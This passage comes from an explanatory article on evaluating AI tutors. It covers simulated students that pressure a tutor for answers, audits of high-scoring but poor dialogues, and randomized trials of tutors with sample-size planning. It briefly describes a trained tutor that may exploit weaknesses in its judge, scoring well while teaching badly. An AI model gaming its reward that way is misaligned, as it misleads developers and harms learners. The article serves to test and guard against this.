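3. **Press for the answer.** Ordinary simulated students are too polite, and Adak and colleagues treat deliberate pressure as a separate problem from a tutor's own tendency to tell. Some test students should beg, claim that the teacher has given permission, or ask for a worked example that happens to have the same numbers. Others should guess: "Is it more than 30? Is it 35? Is it 36?" A tutor that answers each guess honestly hands over the solution without ever stating it. The test also needs students who have a fair reason to ask, such as not knowing a word, because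 a tutor can resist all pressure by refusing to help anyone.

4. **Look for dialogues that score high and teach badly.** Teachers should read the highest-scoring conversations, along with those on which the two judges differ most and those in which the judge is pleased but the student then fails the test. The developer can also write bad lessons on purpose. One might praise every answer, another might ask thoughtful questions about the wrong mistake, and a third might have the student recite a method. If any of them scores well, the measure needs repair, and the tutor needs retraining in case it has already found the same weakness.

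If teachers read 60 randomly chosen dialogues from the top-scoring group and find no bad ones, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of that group are bad. If they find several, a trial would expose real pupils to a fault the developer already knows about.

The held-out judge and student also become less independent as tests the more a developer uses their results to choose between versions. A developer who rejects five versions because the held-out judge scored them badly has used that judge to choose the sixth, and needs a new judge to test that version.

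## Testing the objective against what learners gain

Few studies of AI tutors measure whether anyone learned. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues audited in October 2026, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in real people, and one met the audit's standard for transfer or delayed retention.

Adak and colleagues point out that these figures are not failure rates, because a paper on simulated students may never have set out to measure learning. But even among the 62 studies that gave the tutor an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured what people learned. The count also depends on how strictly one reads the top category. The Taipei sequencing trial falls just below it, although its final exam covered material from months earlier.

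The study in the top category did not find a clear lasting gain. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes it as a one-class experiment that randomly varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. The tutor's help made pupils more accurate on the next question. On a short test a week later, the effect was positive but small and imprecisely estimated.

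### Design choices in a trial

If a school tests a new algebra tutor on pupils who volunteer, the keen ones will sign up, and they would probably have done better anyway. Random assignment solves this problem because chance alone decides who gets the tutor.

The school can randomise pupils, classes or single tutoring sessions. Randomising pupils gives a precise result, but pupils who have the tutor may share it with classmates who don't. Randomising classes reduces sharing but needs more pupils, because pupils in the same class resemble one another. Randomising sessions lets researchers compare two tutors on the same pupil, but it can't measure the effect of using one tutor for months.

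The comparison group determines what the trial shows. If the other pupils do nothing, almost any hour of practice will look good. If they have their usual lesson, the trial shows whether the school should switch. If they use the same exercises without the chat, it shows what the chat adds. The same tutor could do well in the first comparison and badly in the last.

Pupils should take the test without the tutor, and some questions should go beyond what they practised. A pupil who practised 2(x + 5) = 24 shows near transfer if she can solve 3(x − 4) = 18. She shows far transfer if she can work out when two phone contracts would cost the same. A second test with new questions, several weeks later, measures how much she has retained.

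The researchers also have to decide whom to count. Suppose 1,000 pupils get access to the tutor, 400 use it, and the average for all 1,000 is 0.04 SD above the comparison group's. That difference is the effect of offering the tutor, known as the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer did nothing for the other 600, the effect on those who used it was 0.04 / 0.4, or 0.10 SD. Comparing only the 400 users with the comparison group would be a mistake, because those pupils chose to use the tutor and may have been more motivated to begin with.

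### Short trials

An experiment in Turkish high schools, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, shows why learners have to be tested without AI. Some students had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to Oreopoulos and Low, these students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without AI. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. Judged by practice scores alone, unrestricted access would have looked better than no AI. GPT-4 is an old model now, but an unrestricted newer model will probably still give students the answer if they ask for it.

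Restricting access to an AI tutor doesn't always help students learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to study for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could use only after some independent reading, or with the tutor available throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first. This is compatible with the result from Turkey, where the restriction was on the kind of help students got rather than when they could ask for it.

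*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor made for a Harvard physics course with a well-designed active-learning class. Students had one lesson in each format, in random order. The experiment involved 194 students in autumn 2023, according to Shimabukuro (2025). On a test straight after the lesson, students' learning gains were roughly twice as large with the tutor.

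Every student had both kinds of lesson, so differences between students can't easily explain the result. But students took the test immediately afterward, and the tutor had material that experts had prepared for that lesson. The experiment doesn't show whether a general-purpose tutor would do as well, or whether the advantage would last a term.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode, a set of instructions that tells the model to guide students and check their understanding. Over 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics in sessions of about 40 minutes. The comparison group used resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Among all students offered study mode, microeconomics scores were about 15 per cent higher than in the comparison group, the equivalent of 69 marks instead of 60. Neuroscience scores did not clearly differ, although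 technical problems had reduced the time some students spent with the tutor.

OpenAI describes these as early results. The trial found a gain in only one of two subjects, and it is unclear whether the effect depends on the subject or the technical problems hid a gain in the other. The trial also used two variants of study mode that guided students in slightly different ways. OpenAI reports consistent results when comparing each variant with the control group, but does not report whether one taught better than the other.

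### Equivalent to a human tutor

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, run in summer 2026 with 2,383 participants. Students took a test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate study. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. Afterwards they took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points compared with the videos (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). That is about one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27.

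Northcutt and colleagues also tested whether AI and human tutoring were equivalent. An equivalence test sets a margin and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because a small or noisy trial can miss a large difference. They set the margin at 0.25 SD, or 4.09 percentage points. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more, so the result met the standard for equivalence.

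The margin is generous. Human tutoring raised scores by roughly 6.7 points compared with the videos, so an AI tutor could have delivered less than half of that benefit and still counted as equivalent. The interval is more reassuring, since it rules out a loss of much more than a third. In separate analyses, the researchers established equivalence for the Quantitative section but not for the Verbal one. Human tutors had a higher average Verbal gain than any AI tutor, though this doesn't prove that they are better at teaching verbal reasoning.

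The main equivalence test had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, probably because a few human tutors taught a large share of the human sessions, so the result could depend on who those tutors were. Learners took the second test on the same day. The researchers also excluded incomplete and low-effort sessions, so their result describes people who worked with a tutor for an hour, which many schoolchildren given an AI tutor do not do.

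*StudentBench* also offers a rough check on expert ratings. Anthropic's models did well on all three measures of teaching quality, which covered lesson plans, practice problems and conduct in conversation. But among students who started in the top quarter of the Quantitative section, four of the five highest average gains came from Google's Gemini models. That analysis was exploratory, and averages for single tutors are noisy, but it is still a reason not to assume that the best-rated tutor teaches the most.

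### LearnLM with a human supervisor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes Google's British trial of LearnLM, run with the mathematics platform Eedi, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When they missed the first question on a topic, 91 pupils got a written hint and 74 got a text chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted.

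| Outcome after help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Getting the same question right on a second try is weak evidence of learning, because a pupil who rules out her first answer and guesses has a one-in-three chance of success. Human tutors outperformed written hints by 26 percentage points on that question but by only 4.5 on the next topic. An AI tutor rewarded for success on the second try would therefore get credit for help that may make much less difference to the next topic.

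Students tutored by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic than students with human tutors. The paper calls this a clear advantage, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 per cent probability that LearnLM was better, which is encouraging for a small trial but does not settle the question.

Human supervision makes LearnLM's own effect harder to measure. The supervisors approved 76.4 per cent of its messages with at most a tiny edit. Of the messages they changed, 44 per cent needed a different pace, often because pupils were losing patience with LearnLM's questions, and about 20 per cent needed a different tone. Without supervision, LearnLM might have frustrated more pupils. Several tutors also said they picked up teaching ideas from LearnLM's drafts, which may have improved their own sessions and made LearnLM's lead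 look smaller.

### Trials over weeks, terms and years

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode. Google ran the trial with Fab AI over eight weeks, with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 12 schools. Pupils with Guided Learning scored 0.258 SD higher in mathematics than the control group. Teachers planned the lessons, chose the goals and led discussions, so the difference reflects the teaching programme as well as the tutor.

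Pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained most, so the tutor may widen gaps even as it raises the average. In its announcement, Google converts the result into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that pupils normally improve by only 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year, and the conversion is as rough as the similar one in the Taipei trial. Google also reports larger gains in classes that met a target of 12 hours' use, but the extra hours may not have caused the difference, because teachers who met the target may have been better organised.

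Pupils' requests for solutions fell from 25 to 10 per cent of their questions during the trial. Ghahramani takes this as proof that they wanted to understand. But Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2 per cent of its messages, so some pupils may just have learned that asking didn't work.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached pupils without giving answers. The other grades continued with teacher-led practice, other software or a mix of the two.

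The programme raised scores on the district's mathematics test by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. The researchers estimate that active participation throughout the second year raised scores by 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes that he wants to anchor on the 0.14 figure. That choice is more defensible here than in most trials, because many pupils whose results lowered the overall average had left the remedial programme after improving. But 0.14 SD is still an estimate for continuous participants, and a district should not expect that average gain across all the pupils it enrols.

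Oreopoulos and Low kept pupils in the analysis after they left. If Khanmigo helped some pupils catch up and leave, dropping them would have skewed the remaining group towards pupils it had not helped. When the researchers dropped these pupils as a check, the remaining Khanmigo pupils had starting scores 0.09 SD below those of the remaining comparison pupils. The estimated effect hardly changed, but in another trial it might have.

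*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in several disciplines at a large American public university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in the course's online learning system by 0.90 SD. The estimated losses in grades were greater among students whose parents had not been to university.

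Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced existing learning activities. The fall in participation fits this explanation, although some students may have asked the tutor about things they would otherwise have looked up on the course site, which may not be a loss. Grades are also a less direct measure of learning than an unaided test, because they can include coursework and participation marks. Still, a fall of 0.37 SD is too large to dismiss, and a developer who looked only at conversations with the tutor would have missed it.

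### When hardly anyone uses the tutor

In the Tennessee trial, 96 per cent of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of their practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, which produced no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

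Pupils in the Tennessee programme did about 30 extra minutes of Khan Academy practice a week. Their gains were close to what earlier research would predict from that much practice without AI, so the extra practice could account for the whole effect. Oreopoulos and Low still can't rule out that Khanmigo helped the pupils who did use it.

Use can be much lower still. Pupils in one after-school trial were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week on an AI tutoring platform, according to LA School Report. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that they averaged about two minutes a week when they worked alone and three minutes when a human tutor supported them.

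When learners rarely use a tutor, a trial can be almost useless for judging how well it teaches. Suppose using the tutor for an hour a week would raise scores by 0.30 SD, and the benefit is proportional to time. At two minutes a week, the average gain would be 0.01 SD. A trial would need about 157,000 learners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A smaller trial would probably find no effect, and the developer might wrongly blame the tutor's objective.

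If researchers compare only the pupils who use each tutor regularly, a tutor that drives away the weakest pupils will seem to teach better. Average persistence in usage logs rises in the same way when less persistent students leave. Researchers should compare all the pupils assigned to each tutor and report usage as a separate result.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Comparison | Test | Result with AI |
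|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | Active-learning class | Straight after the lesson | Learning gains about doubled |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook only | Exam after studying | +0.23 SD |
| OpenAI | Ordinary online resources | Exams after study sessions | About 15% higher in one subject, no clear difference in the other |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Human tutor | Same day | Equivalent overall within 0.25 SD |
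| Google and Eedi | Human tutor | First question on the next topic | +5.5 percentage points, interval includes zero |
| Ghahramani | Control group | After an eight-week programme | +0.258 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual remedial sessions | District test each term | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Liu and colleagues | Sections without the tutor | Final grades | −0.37 SD |

The numbers cannot be used to rank the tutors, because a standard deviation on a physics quiz represents a different amount of knowledge from one on a district test, and each tutor was compared with a different alternative. For example, the Harvard tutor replaced one lesson, while students used Khanmigo alongside practice software, which some comparison classes also had in another form.

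Supervised time probably explains some of the differences. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built Gemini into their lessons, 69 per cent of pupils met the target for use. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in India that gave pupils protected, supervised time to practise on Khan Academy. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half an SD over 31 weeks, which suggests that supervised time can matter a lot even without a new tutor. But it doesn't guarantee that pupils will talk to a tutor, since the Tennessee pupils also had supervised time and rarely wrote to Khanmigo.

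The timing of the test may matter as much. Several of the most favourable results come from tests taken within hours, when learners still remember the explanation. The longer trials in the table also differ in their pupils, subjects and tutors, so they don't prove that gains fade. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to test the same learners soon after tutoring and again later.

A tutor's effect also depends on what learners would otherwise have done. Even a mediocre tutor may help learners who would have been idle, while a better one may do harm if it replaces a good seminar. Software can also direct students to other help. Meyer, Page and colleagues found in *Let's Chat* that messages from a chatbot that did not use generative AI raised university students' grades and their use of academic support such as tutoring. Trials should therefore record homework, reading and questions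 to teachers, as well as time with the tutor.

### Why a trial of a product rarely tests its objective

A school that buys an AI tutor gets a model, an objective, an interface, a set of exercises and often some teacher training. A trial of the product compares this whole package with whatever the other pupils have. This is the right trial for a school deciding whether to buy, but if scores rise, the developer still doesn't know whether the objective contributed.

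In a Tennessee trial, pupils with Khanmigo also got exercises matched to their latest test scores. If Khan Academy had trained Khanmigo on a better measure of curiosity, the trial could not have separated the effect of that measure from the effect of the exercises. A poor result is equally hard to interpret, because pupils may not gain from a good objective if they don't open the product.

The trials in Turkey and Milan came closer to isolating the effect of one choice. In Turkey, two groups of students had versions of GPT-4 that gave different kinds of help. In the Bocconi trial in Milan, the researchers varied training in causal reasoning separately from access to ChatGPT. Neither trial compared tutors trained on different rewards.

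### A trial of two objectives

A direct test would train two tutors that differ only in their reward. Both would start from the same model and practise on the same problems with the same simulated student for the same number of training steps. Tutor A's reward would be the simulated student's learning gain, with gates for making false statements and giving away the solution. Tutor B would have the same reward and gates, plus points for responding to the student's feelings, raising questions worth pursuing and asking for reasons.

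Researchers should train at least three tutors on each reward, using different random seeds, because a single lucky training run could be mistaken for a better objective. Before any pupil takes part, teachers should read conversations from both kinds of tutor without knowing which is which. If they can't tell the difference, the trial would have little to test.

The researchers would then randomly assign pupils to tutor A, tutor B or written hints, all with the same exercises. The hints group is needed because A and B could do equally well without either teaching more than the hints. Pupils would work in two supervised lessons a week for ten weeks. Both tutors should also reply equally fast, since reply speed could be linked to learning. Northcutt and colleagues found that in Quantitative sessions, faster replies went with more messages from students. Students who sent more messages tended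 to do more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice tended to gain more.

People who have not seen either reward should write the outcome measures, so that the measures serve as an audit test of the objective. The table gives one possible set for a mathematics course.

| Value | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Unaided problems of the practised kind, with some near and far transfer | End of the course and six weeks later |
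| Curiosity | Choice of activity in a free half-hour, with more on the topic among the options | Two weeks after the course |
| Critical thinking | Unaided judgements of sound and faulty arguments, without saying how many are faulty | End of the course and six weeks later |
| Empathy, tutor's conduct | Pupils' brief reports of how they feel, compared with how the tutor responds | At random moments during lessons |
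| Empathy, learner's own | An ungraded reply to a message from a lonely newcomer | Six weeks after the course |

A mathematics tutor may have no effect on how pupils treat a newcomer, so that measure belongs in the trial only if the developer claims that the tutor makes learners more empathetic. If the developer claims only that the tutor treats pupils well, the reports during lessons are enough.

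The number of pupils depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

pupils. The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If d is 0.1, the answer is about 1,570 in each group. Halving d to 0.05 would quadruple it.

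Several practical details change this number:

| Assumptions for a difference of 0.1 SD in mastery | Pupils per group |
|---|---|
| No starting test, and everyone takes the final test | 1,570 |
| Starting test that correlates at 0.7 with the final test | 800 |
| The same, but 20 per cent of pupils miss the final test | 1,000 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because there are four main outcomes | 1,420 |
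| The same, but randomising whole classes instead of pupils | 4,270 |

The starting test explains 0.7², or 49 per cent, of the variation in final scores, leaving 51 per cent as noise. The stricter threshold reduces the false-alarm rate for each outcome from 5 to 1.25 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across four outcomes at or below 5 per cent. The last row is for classes of 21 tested pupils, with 10 per cent of the remaining variation lying between classes, which triples the number of pupils needed.

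A trial that randomises pupils would therefore need 1,420 in each of three groups, or 4,260 in total. That is more than any of the trials described here enrolled, but a large homework platform could recruit that many. For the other values, if no starting measure helps to predict them, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 SD or more, rather than 0.1. It would also be large enough for the free half-hour test of curiosity.

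Recruiting more pupils doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. Suppose tutors trained on the same reward vary in their effect on mastery by 0.03 SD between runs. With three tutors per reward, this adds a standard error of about 0.024 SD to the comparison, almost as much as the 0.030 SD from the limited number of pupils. A developer who expects larger variation between runs should train more tutors instead of recruiting more pupils.

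The researchers should state in the plan, before the trial, what would count against the new objective. If tutor B improves curiosity and its pupils' mastery scores do not differ significantly from those of tutor A's pupils, the extra aims could still have reduced mastery. The researchers could set a margin of 0.1 SD for the difference in mastery and check whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within it. With this many pupils and little variation between training runs, the interval would extend about 0.05 to 0.07 SD either side of the estimate, so the trial could meet that standard if the true difference were close to zero.

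If B's judge scores rise but its pupils do no better than A's on any outcome, the added rewards probably measure how the tutor sounds rather than what learners gain. If B's pupils become more curious but score 0.15 SD lower on mastery, the measures may be valid, and teachers would have to decide whether the gain in curiosity justifies the loss in mastery.
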